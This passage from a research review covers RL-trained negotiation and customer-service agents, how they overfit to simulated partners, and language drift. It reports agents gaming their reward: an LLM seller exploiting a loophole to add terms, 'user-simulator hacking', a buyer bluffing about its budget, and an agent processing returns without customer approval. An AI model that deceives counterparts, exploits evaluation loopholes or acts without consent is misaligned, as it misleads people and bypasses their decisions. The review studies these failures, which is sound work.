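|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
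| Imitation, dialogue acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Imitation, dialogue acts, with rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Utility reward, dialogue acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

The utility averages evidently cover only completed deals, since an agent that failed in most of its games could not otherwise average 1.00. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, the dialogue-act agent averages about −0.56 with people, compared with −0.11 for the imitation agent it started from. On Deal or No Deal, the same training lowered the score with people from 5.2 to 3.3, and only 38 percent of games ended in agreement.

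He and colleagues traced the problem to the training partner. The imitation model often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people got annoyed with a partner who refused to compromise. Separating strategy from wording had fixed the agent's sentences but not its incentive to keep insisting.

Training on milder rewards did not work reliably with people either. On CraigslistBargain, the average utility difference between the two sides was 0.56 with the dialogue-act agent trained for fairness and 0.12 with the imitation agent. The agent trained for length had learned to ask more questions and to put off making a formal offer, even after the two sides had agreed on a deal. Its conversations on Craigslist items were still shorter than the imitation agent's, averaging 11.8 turns against 14.0, and only 40 percent of these conversations ended in agreement. On Deal or No Deal its conversations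 were longer, averaging 11.0 turns against 7.0.

The best results came from a version with no reinforcement learning. A learned model chose the type of act, and a hand-written rule set the price by splitting the difference between the two sides' current proposals. This version averaged about −0.08 on Craigslist items with failures counted, slightly above the imitation agent, and people rated it the most human-like of the programs. The rule built in the fact that a small concession can save a deal, which the agents had not learned from the frozen partner. Later researchers also tested He and colleagues' agents against several kinds of simulated buyer.

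### Changing the reward or the partner

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why an imitation model yields so easily. About 80 percent of the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal end in agreement, so a model trained on them learns to agree almost regardless of the terms. In one simulated game, the partner valued the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. The trained agent asked for the hat and all the balls. The partner replied "deal" and kept only the two books, losing 8 to 0. An agent that practises on such a partner has no reason to make concessions. When Chawla and colleagues paired two of these trained agents, both kept restating what they wanted until the game reached its turn limit.

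They tried two remedies. One changes the reward, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to describe people's dislike of unequal outcomes:

$$U = x - a\,\max(0,\,y-x) - b\,\max(0,\,x-y)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's points and $y$ is its partner's. Setting $a$ and $b$ to 0 gives the usual *selfish* reward. Chawla and colleagues' *fair* reward sets both to 0.75, so the agent loses three quarters of a point for every point by which the two scores differ. Under this reward, the 8–0 deal is worth 2 to the agent, while a 6–5 deal is worth 5.25.

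The other remedy keeps the selfish reward but changes the training partner. The researchers froze an agent that had already learned to be uncompromising and trained a new agent against it. If the two were still talking after 20 messages, both received zero points. Repeating a demand now led to deadlock, so the new agent could earn points only by finding an offer its partner would accept.

Combining two rewards with three frozen partners gave six agents. About 100 people played against each, one game per person:

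| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

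The first row shows the standard agent, trained as Lewis and colleagues trained theirs but without planning. Replacing its yielding partner with a stubborn one halved the rate of failed deals. A fair-minded partner led to the highest failure rate, which fits the explanation that an agent learns to hold out when its partner is accommodating. With the fair reward, the failure rate stayed near 5 percent with every partner.

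Chawla and colleagues call the selfish agent with the selfish partner superior, but they found no significant differences in the points the six agents earned for themselves. This agent's advantage was that its human partners scored about 1.5 points more. In one game, it gave up a book worth 2 points to itself and 10 to the person, took a ball and two hats, and scored 7. People still liked the agents with the fair reward better and were more satisfied with the results.

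The stubborn partner was unrealistic, since people do compromise, but it helped because it erred in a different direction from the imitation model and did not reward repetition. However, the designer has to know which tactic to discourage before choosing such a partner. Chawla and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, but found that training became unstable when the partner was not fixed.

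Their standard agent failed to reach agreement less often than the 2017 version, which failed in 33 percent of its games with people. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Lewis and colleagues counted an agreement only if both sides recorded the same split. Chawla and colleagues found that the two records conflicted in nearly 30 percent of cases, usually because the agent or the person made a mistake, and corrected them by hand. Some of the 2017 failures may therefore have been recording errors rather than refusals. The two experiments also used different crowd-working platforms and different amounts of training.

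Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness*, gave their agent a model of its opponent. Before each move, the agent predicts how the other side would respond to a tentative dialogue act, then uses that prediction as an extra input when it chooses what to do. It earned 5.2 points with people, compared with 4.5 for a rerun of the 2017 agent with both reinforcement learning and planning. However, the new agent also learned over dialogue acts instead of words. The improvement may have come from either change, because the researchers did not test a version without the predictor on people.

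Zhang and colleagues also showed that other programs can expose the weakness. The 2017 design reached a deal with the imitation model in 94.4 percent of games but with a copy of itself in only 67.5 percent. The exact size of this drop is doubtful, because the average scores they reported for the second pairing imply a deal rate of about 92 percent if a failed deal is worth zero.

### Large language models trained to negotiate

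Two studies from 2026 show some of the same tactics in large language models, although neither tested its agents with people. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. Training used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs several conversations on the same scenario and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The sellers trained against two frozen GPT models and were tested against the newer GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A program scored each negotiation from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal.

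The smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, overfitted badly as a seller when the researchers trained it at ten times their standard learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Its average score rose by 0.050, but the whole gain came from the GPT buyer, against which it gained 0.112. Its score against Claude did not change measurably (−0.012). More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and when it failed to reach a deal, it repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns.

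This seller also did something similar to saying "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. The training software let a seller add new terms when accepting an offer, and closed the deal on those terms even if the buyer had never offered them. The test software ignored added terms, but the seller still included them in 56 percent of the deals it closed by accepting an offer, compared with at most 5 percent for the untrained models. The seller had exploited a loophole in the rules of the training environment rather than a weakness in the buyer.

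The other sellers did not show this pattern. At three times the standard learning rate, the largest model improved from 0.542 to 0.623 and scored almost equally against the two test buyers. It had also moved further from its starting model than the overfitted seller had (a KL divergence of 0.437 compared with 0.313). Testing against a buyer from another model family therefore identified the agent that was exploiting its partners, whereas measuring how far each agent had moved did not.

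Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the language model Qwen3-30B to buy products from a frozen copy of itself. The reward was the share the buyer captured of the bargaining range, from the seller's cost to the buyer's budget. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, which removed the most obvious way to exploit the simulated seller, but the seller could still agree too easily to low prices above its cost.

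The buyer was stubborn early in training. In the first 12 rounds it learned to open with very low offers. Over the next eight it argued for prices that the seller kept refusing, and its deal rate fell to the lowest point of the run. It then raised its opening offers and began to make concessions. Later in training it lowered its opening offers again without losing deals. Because this simulated seller could refuse, the buyer's stubbornness lowered its reward during training, as it did with Chawla and colleagues' uncompromising partner.

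The finished buyer earned a reward of 0.766 against its usual seller and 0.408 against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced before. Part of this drop came from GPT-5.4 being a tougher seller, since GPT-5.4's own score as a buyer fell from 0.402 to 0.182 between the same two sellers. But the GPT-5.4 buyer closed about 91 percent of its deals with both, while the trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92 to 75 percent. Lewis and colleagues also saw deals lost to firmer partners, in their case people. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.117. It still outscored every untrained model in all these tests, so much of what it had learned carried over.

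The agent sometimes lied to persuade. When bargaining over a 70-dollar beauty product, it had a budget of 56 dollars but opened at 10, moved up to 30 and wrote "I can go no higher", and the seller accepted. Like feigned interest, this bluff works because the other side cannot check it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a negotiator tougher. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), a study of single-price bargaining, reports that the reinforcement stage restored the rate of completed deals but reduced the gain from them.

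The tactics reported so far compare as follows:

| Tactic | Recurrent networks | Language models | Dependence on the training set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one demand | Lewis and colleagues; He and colleagues; Chawla and colleagues | The overfitted seller; the Qwen buyer, temporarily | High: people often walk away |
| Agreeing, then changing the terms | Lewis and colleagues | The overfitted seller | High: people object, and the test software ignored the added terms |
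| Bluffing about interests or limits | Lewis and colleagues | The Qwen buyer | Low: the other side cannot check |
| Delaying the formal offer | He and colleagues, under the length reward | Not reported | Unclear: few deals with people |
| Opening with an ambitious offer | He and colleagues, under the utility reward | The Qwen buyer; the larger Gemma sellers | Unknown for language models |

Ambitious openings may be the hardest of these to judge without human partners. At three times the standard learning rate, the two larger Gemma sellers named specific terms in their first message in 77 and nearly 100 percent of negotiations, up from 2 and 26 percent before training. Those terms would have given the seller about 0.75 if accepted unchanged, and the final deals gave it about 0.13 less. Tabacof and Joglekar cite earlier findings that language-model buyers favour the first proposal they receive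 and that deals between language models stay close to the opening offer. If the openings do cause the gain, they could work on both GPT and Claude buyers because of a shared weakness, so testing on a second model family would not show whether they work on people. The researchers did not isolate the effect of the opening, and the seller that improved most, a 4.5-billion-parameter model, named terms in its first message only 21 percent of the time.

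## Booking and service agents overfitted to a simulated customer

A negotiating agent gains when its partner gives in, so it can exploit a simulated partner that gives in too easily. A booking or customer service agent can also overfit to its simulated customer, even though the two share a goal, such as a flight on the right day or a refund for the right item. The agent is rewarded for completing conversations with one particular simulated customer, so it can learn that customer's habits instead of learning to serve people.

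### The first cross-tests

In the early 2000s, researchers usually tested a learned strategy on the same simulated user that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues compared this practice with a *cross-test*, in which the agent meets a simulated user it did not train with. They had recordings of 697 conversations between 97 people and four hand-built travel-booking systems, and they fitted three user models to these recordings. All three produce short codes, such as "destination = London", rather than sentences:

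- The *bigram* model picks a reply using only the system's last move and how often each reply followed that move in the recordings.
- The *Levin* model allows only replies that fit the system's move. Asked for a date, it may give the date and perhaps some further details.
- The *Pietquin* model adds a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction to the Levin model.

Each agent had to collect and confirm four details of a one-way flight: the two cities, the date and the time. Each detail could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gave 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 states. In each turn the agent could ask for a detail, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing, or leave it out. The agents learned by Q-learning over 100,000 training cycles. The test score gave 25 points for each detail filled and another 25 for each one confirmed, minus 1 for every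 system action, so a perfect conversation scored a little under 200.

The agent trained with the bigram user averaged 129.9 when tested with that same user. On this usual test, it looked 20 percent better than the best hand-built system, which had averaged 108.2 with people. With the Pietquin user, the same agent averaged 62.9, lower than the good hand-built systems. The agent trained with the Pietquin user scored above 129.9 with that user, so the bigram agent's low score was not simply due to the Pietquin user being harder to serve.

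All three agents, however, did about equally well with the bigram user, so testing only on that user would not have shown which agent was weak. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a strategy learned with a good user model also works on poorer ones. But the Pietquin model is an extension of the Levin model, so when an agent trained on one succeeds with the other, that is weaker evidence than success with an unrelated user would be.

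The bigram agent failed because it often confirmed a detail implicitly and added nothing else. In the recordings, people had replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, and the bigram user model learned to reply to any such turn. The agent could therefore mention London, ask nothing, and still get an answer. People have little reason to respond to a correct statement, and the Levin and Pietquin models usually don't reply to one. With the Pietquin user, the agent often repeated its confirmations for several turns and lost a point for each turn.

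Testing an agent on its training simulator overstates its performance because the test estimates $J(\pi, P_{\text{sim}})$, the same quantity that training has already maximised. The result still includes the whole transfer gap, and more test conversations only make the inflated estimate more precise. Longer training does not remove the problem either. When Schatzmann and colleagues ran a million training cycles instead of 100,000, the strategies did not change.

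Because human trials are expensive, they also checked the learned strategies against the recordings. If a strategy is good, recorded conversations in which a system happened to act similarly should have scored higher than the rest. Similarity and score were only weakly correlated, at 0.28 (Pietquin), 0.21 (Levin) and 0.16 (bigram), the same order as in the self-tests. They judged the bigram correlation not statistically significant, using a threshold of 0.195, but that is the usual threshold for about 100 conversations and they had 643. The main limitation is that no system in the recordings behaved like the learned strategies, so the check cannot show how people would have reacted to them.

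### Hand-written rules and a learned simulator

Kreyssig and colleagues ran cross-tests in 2018 to compare their neural user simulator, which had learned from 1,609 restaurant-search dialogues, with the rule-following agenda-based simulator. They trained five agents on each and tested every agent in 1,000 dialogues with each simulator. The average success rates were:

| Training simulator | Training dialogues | Success with the neural simulator | Success with the rule-based simulator |
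|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Rule-based | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Rule-based | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

Agents trained on the rule-based simulator failed more than half the time with the neural one. Agents trained on the neural simulator did well with both, but longer training made them slightly better with the neural simulator and slightly worse with the rule-based one. This happened with all five starting points, and Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the agents were learning to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings. The rule-trained agents improved with both simulators as training continued, even though they transferred far worse. A falling score on the other simulator is therefore a sign of overfitting, but agents can overfit without it.

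The researchers then recruited crowd workers to find restaurants using four of the agents, in 250 dialogues per agent, and to judge whether each dialogue had succeeded. Two of the agents had been trained on the neural simulator and two on the rule-based one. Each pair consisted of the agent that had done best when tested with the neural simulator and the one that had done best with the rule-based simulator. The pair trained on the neural simulator succeeded in 91.8 and 93.4 percent of dialogues, respectively, and the pair trained on the rule-based simulator in 90.0 and 88.5 percent. In both pairs, the agent that had done best with the simulator it was not trained on also did better with people.

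That pattern fits the idea of overfitting, but the margins within each pair are about 1.5 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 2.5. Even the neural simulator's combined advantage, a little over 3 points, is slightly less than twice its standard error. Cross-tests can also exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people. People rated one rule-trained agent successful 90.0 percent of the time in the human trial, but it had managed only 71.5 percent with the neural simulator. This may be partly because every restaurant request in that trial could be met, whereas simulated customers sometimes had to change their requests.

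### Six simulators, tested on each other and on people

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated customers for the restaurant tasks in MultiWOZ. Three chose their next dialogue act from a hand-written agenda, and two used a neural network trained on the dialogues. Each of these five then put the act into words by filling in a template, retrieving a human-written sentence or generating a new one. The sixth used a single network for both steps.

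The researchers trained one agent with each simulator. Each agent chose among six dialogue acts, such as presenting a restaurant or asking for reservation details. The researchers then ran 200 conversations for every pairing of agent and simulator, and 100 crowd workers tested each agent. The last column counts a partly solved problem as half.

| Training simulator | Success with its own simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
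|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned acts, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned acts, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
| Single network | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The agent with the highest score on its own simulator ranked fifth with people, and the agent that did best with people had the second-lowest score on its own simulator. Across the six agents, the rank correlation with the human results is close to zero for scores on an agent's own simulator and about 0.83 for average scores on the other five. There are only six agents, and the human results have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, but scores on the held-out simulators were a much better predictor of how well an agent would serve people.

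The other simulators were less useful for predicting the size of the difference. The agents trained on learned acts succeeded with them only about half the time, but solved around 80 percent of people's problems. As in the 2018 trial, agents did worse with unfamiliar simulators than with real people.

Shi and colleagues traced the weakness of these agents to too little practice with requests for alternatives. A rule in the agenda lets the simulated customer ask for other options after hearing a recommendation. In one conversation, the agent suggests a Chinese restaurant called Charlie Chan, the agenda-based customer asks "are there any other options?", and the agent offers Jinling Noodle Bar. The learned simulators followed the main paths through the recorded dialogues and asked this question less often, so agents trained with them had less chance to learn how to answer it. Such an agent's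 training score overstates how well it will do with people, even though the agent has not found a trick.

Changing only the simulator's wording could also cause a large drop in success. The agent trained with an agenda-based simulator that used templates succeeded in 97.5 percent of conversations with that simulator, but in 54.0 percent when the simulator kept the agenda and retrieved human-written sentences instead.

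The simulator that readers judged most realistic did not train the best agent. Ten volunteers read simulated dialogues and gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74 out of 5. They gave the agenda with retrieved sentences 3.74, although it produced the agent that people liked best. The two studies do not settle whether rules or learning make a better simulator, since Kreyssig and colleagues got better agents from a learned simulator and Shi and colleagues got them from a hand-written agenda. In both studies, the better simulator exposed its agents to situations or wording that the weaker ones left out.

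### Language models as customers

Zeng and colleagues found the same kind of overfitting in 2026 with a language model as the customer. They trained Qwen-32B as a service agent, without first showing it example conversations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. They ran the training twice, changing only the customer's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of 1.0, the model samples words with the probabilities it has learned. At 0.1, it nearly always picks the most likely word, so if two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, these become about 98 and 2 percent. This made the low-temperature customer's phrasing much more predictable.

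During training, the agent with the predictable, low-temperature customer earned more reward and reached its plateau sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-Bench at successive points in training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the test customer, the low-temperature agent kept its high scores. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. The decline came from the change of customer, since the benchmark was the same in both tests.

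Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They argue that the agent learns phrasings that reliably draw extra hints or favourable answers from this particular simulator, so its training reward keeps rising while its general ability declines. They infer this from the shape of the curves, but an agent that hears only a narrow range of replies may also forget how to handle others without having learned to extract hints. Under either explanation, a more varied simulated customer should help, and later researchers extended this remedy to training with several simulators.

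The reward in this system comes from the database check described earlier. A program counts the rows that differ from the correct version, ignoring technical fields such as timestamps, and the agent succeeds only if the count is zero. During training, the reward falls when the agent moves the database away from the correct state or tries to break a rule that the database enforces.

Even this exact check did not prevent overfitting, because the customer was still simulated. If a certain question makes the simulated customer volunteer an order number or second choice that a person would not mention, an agent that asks it reaches the correct database more often and earns the reward.

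The same study's main results should be read with some caution for this reason. Zeng and colleagues' best agent succeeded in 79.5 percent of τ²-Bench tasks, close to GPT-5's 80.0 percent, but it was tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the same model it had trained with, while GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1. They did train the agent at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that transferred well in the smaller experiment. Even a customer model the agent has not trained with may be more lenient than people. *MIMESIS* reports *τ*-bench tests in which one fixed agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people and 82 to 84 percent with three leading models as customers.

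This kind of overfitting does not always appear, or is not always large enough to measure. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent on retail tasks with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b as the customer. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes this advantage was gone, and the agent trained with gpt-oss-120b outscored the other when gpt-oss-20b was the customer. All these differences were within the variation between test rounds, and the two customers came from the same model family, so they may have behaved similarly in many ways.

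The same researchers showed that a lower score with a difficult customer does not by itself prove overfitting. They replaced about 40 percent of the customer's sentences with a marker meaning "inaudible". On the retail tasks, the success rate of the agent trained with a fully audible customer fell 12.7 points, from 53.9 to 41.2 percent. The untrained model's success rate fell 14.7 points, from 46.7 to 32.0 percent, so training had not made the agent more fragile on this measure. On a set of booking tasks, however, the trained agent lost more than the untrained model, 10.9 points against 8.3.

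### Exploitation in a transcript

An agent can exploit a simulated customer while using normal wording and completing the task, so the exploitation is hard to spot from its sentences. The signs are what the agent leaves out and what the customer tolerates.

All the agents in the 2005 study opened by requesting the two cities, the date and the time at once. On average they asked for more than 90 percent of the missing details in each state, while the hand-built systems asked for 24 to 43 percent. The simulated users answered without difficulty. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that so many questions would cause more recognition errors with real callers and make more of them hang up. They found this pattern by examining the strategies. The cross-tests could not reveal it, because none of the three user models included how people react to many questions at once.

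Acting without confirmation is a more worrying sign in language-model agents. Bao and colleagues looked at conversations in which the agent had asked the customer to approve a change and the customer's "yes" was inaudible. The untrained model asked again in 74 percent of cases and went ahead in 18 percent. After training with the fully audible customer, the agent went ahead in 78 percent. In a transcript, it would describe the return, receive no intelligible answer, and issue the return. Presumably the training customer approved so reliably that waiting for the answer rarely changed the result. The reward also contributed, because the final database looks the same whether or not the customer agreed.

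Sometimes the simulated customer is the one behaving oddly. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, describe a simulated shopper who accepts a refund in store credit against its goal, and a simulated traveller who is supposed to have no credit card details but makes some up when the booking requires them. They sorted the failures they found in 52 conversations with two small language models as customers. In a third of these failures the customer forgot or confused part of the goal, and in 23 percent it contradicted its instructions.

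Whether an agent would learn to exploit such mistakes depends on its reward. An agent rewarded for closing cases would benefit from offering store credit first or insisting on a card number. Under an exact database check, the unwanted store credit counts as a failure, so the reward discourages offering it. Mehri and colleagues studied the customers rather than agents trained on them, so their examples show that agents could exploit these mistakes but not that they learn to.

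Developers cannot rely on existing quality scores to find flawed simulated customers before training. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users and tested four published evaluation methods on them. No method detected more than six of the ten, and some overall scores favoured users instructed to accept broken work.

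## Language drift and the penalties that hold it back

Language drift is the loss of ordinary grammar or word meaning. It is a separate failure from exploiting a simulated partner, since most agents that do that still write readable English. Drift is most severe when two models learn together, because each can adapt to the other's odd wording.

### How two models leave English

In the Deal or No Deal study, Facebook researchers let both negotiators learn before settling on a frozen partner. Lewis's slides about the study, *Deal of No Deal?*, reproduce some of the resulting messages. One agent wrote "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. The other answered "balls have zero to me to me to me" and went on repeating "to me". *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates a similar message, "i i can i i i everything else",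 as a claim to three items, leaving the rest to the partner. On this reading, the agents had begun to express a quantity by repeating a word.

Some of the repetition may have meant nothing. One message in the slides is a single "i" followed by full stops. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a later experiment in which a model with no incentive to end its message tended to repeat the same word.

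Drift starts with small accidents. An agent samples a slightly odd sentence, the partner happens to respond well, and the reward makes both the sentence and the response more likely. Ordinary English would have earned the same reward, so nothing pulls the pair back. Suppose one agent sees a situation $o$ and sends message $m$ with probability $S(m \mid o)$, and the other then takes action $a$ with probability $L(a \mid m)$. The reward depends only on

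$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_m S(m \mid o)\, L(a \mid m)$$

If both agents swap the words "hat" and "ball" everywhere, this sum has the same terms in a different order, and every deal comes out as before. English is therefore only one of a huge number of codes that earn the same reward. With a frozen partner, $L$ cannot change, so an agent that swaps the two words gets the wrong items. The agent can still drop any grammar that its partner ignores.

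The exchange became famous because of a false story. In its June 2017 announcement, Facebook had described the problem and the decision to freeze one agent. In July, Fast Co. Design published some of the odd messages, and other outlets soon reported that Facebook had shut down its robots for inventing a language. Mike Lewis, the study's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and no shutdown. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those runs and changed the training.

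A similar story spread in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels and a secret language. Kahn argues that this was almost certainly not drift. The agents ran on models whose parameters no longer changed, so rewards on the site could not have taught them a code. Their training text included plenty of science fiction and, very likely, news coverage of the 2017 experiment. One researcher traced two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

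Two models can also develop a code without starting from English. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two agents symbols with no preset meaning. One agent saw an object that had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, for 64 possible combinations. The other had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each agent earned 1 point if the final answer was right and lost 10 if it was wrong.

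The pairs always learned to solve the training objects perfectly, but how they did so depended on the symbols available:

- With 64 symbols each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. Symbols 14 and 31 together meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 and 1. The pair had no codes for new objects and got only 25.6 percent of them right.
- With 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, enough to name every attribute and value, the pair still did not use them as names. The meaning of an answer depended on the round in which the agent gave it.
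- With 4 answer symbols and no memory of the previous round, the answering agent finally used symbols consistently. When the question was about colour, "1" always meant blue. The pair got 74.4 percent of new objects right.

The agents could therefore earn a perfect training score whether or not an outsider could follow their conversation. Their symbols acquired stable meanings only after the researchers removed the easier alternatives.

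### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides drift into three kinds. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker starts as a captioning model that has learned to describe pictures in English but not to tell two pictures apart. It then trains for reward together with a listener model.

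*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. The researchers measure it by the log probability that a separately trained language model gives to each message. The captioning model's messages averaged −8.6. After training for reward with no penalty, the average was −442, and a typical message began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. With a KL penalty, the average was −11.8.

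*Semantic drift* is a change in what words refer to. The researchers again measure it with a log probability, but from a model that also takes the picture as input, so a fluent sentence about the wrong thing should score low. Where human captions exist, they also count how many words and three-word sequences the message shares with them. One speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. That speaker's average log probability was −8.8, not far below the captioning model's −7.7, so occasional changes of meaning barely affect this measure.

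*Pragmatic drift* is a difference between what the trained listener understands and what a person would. The researchers estimate it by subtracting people's success rate from the trained listener's. To test whether it could occur in perfect English, they restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture. When training could change only the choice of caption, the listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and people 92 percent. When training could also change both agents' image-processing networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener had learned to take it as something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or a darker image.

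Tests of the text alone cannot find this third kind of drift, because every sentence is correct English and true of the picture. The drift is purely a private convention between the agents trained together, so detecting it requires a listener that did not take part in the training. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a separate listener on human captions and then froze it, and it predicted how well people would understand each speaker.

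The speaker that wrote about the tent in the tree was one of a group that could not change how they worded captions. These speakers drew 20 candidate captions from the frozen captioning model and learned only which one to send, much as He and colleagues' negotiators learned strategy but not wording. The best of them reached 86 percent with people, compared with 78 percent for the captioning model. Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, separated strategy from wording in a similar way for restaurant search. Their two agents first learned to read and write English from recorded dialogues. The agents then trained together by exchanging written English, but this changed only their choice of dialogue acts.

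### Four remedies in a translation game

Lee and colleagues built a translation task to measure drift and compare remedies. One model translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. They used about 30,000 photographs with captions in all three languages, so they could also compare the English with a correct version. They scored both translations with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

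Both models first learned ordinary translation from transcripts of talks. In the game, the first model's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, and the second learned to produce that sentence from the first model's output. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". The second model's German still correctly described him as an older man. Another pair of models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

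**Interleaved supervised updates.** The simplest remedy is to keep practising on human text. Lewis and colleagues alternated reward updates with imitation updates, and later researchers often add the two objectives together:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) varied the weight $\alpha$. At 0.1, the German score was high but the English deteriorated. At 1 and 5, the English did not deteriorate, but the German score ended 0.9 and 3.6 points below their own method's. They note that the human text may also be noisy, scarce or only loosely related to the task. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), they report that this kind of training can collapse at a late stage.

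**Visual grounding.** Lee and colleagues changed the reward instead. They first added the log probability of the English message under a language model, which favours fluent sentences whether or not they are faithful to the French. With a language model trained on general text, the English score recovered to 21.6, but the translator overused common words and scattered quotation marks through its captions. The researchers then added a third term, which measures how well the message matches the photograph:

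$$R = \log p_B(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_G(\text{image} \mid m)$$

Here $p_B$ is the second translator's probability, $p_{LM}$ is the language model's, and $p_G$ comes from a model that matches captions to pictures. The image term raised the English score to 23.7. With a language model trained on captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to its starting value, and the German score was about 28. The researchers saw no cases like "punk" in the models trained with all three terms. But a conversation about a refund has no photograph, so a dialogue designer would need some other record of what the words refer to.

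**Seeded iterated learning.** Lu and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current pair of models, the *students*, to make a pair of *teachers*.
2. Train the teachers together for task reward, for a limited number of updates.
3. Have the first teacher translate a set of French sentences into English, and train the first student to imitate the results, again for a limited number of updates.
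4. Train the second student to work with the first student's new English.

The imitation phase is kept short so that the student picks up the regular patterns in the teacher's output but not the accidental ones. In most rounds, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. The German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score did not fall. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score began to drop at once. The method had trouble with rare words, and it did not make the English match the pictures any better.

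**A KL penalty with a moving reference.** In 2022, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, penalised the first translator for departing from a slowly changing copy of itself. After each update, they moved the parameters $\bar\theta$ of this reference model a small way towards the translator's current parameters $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

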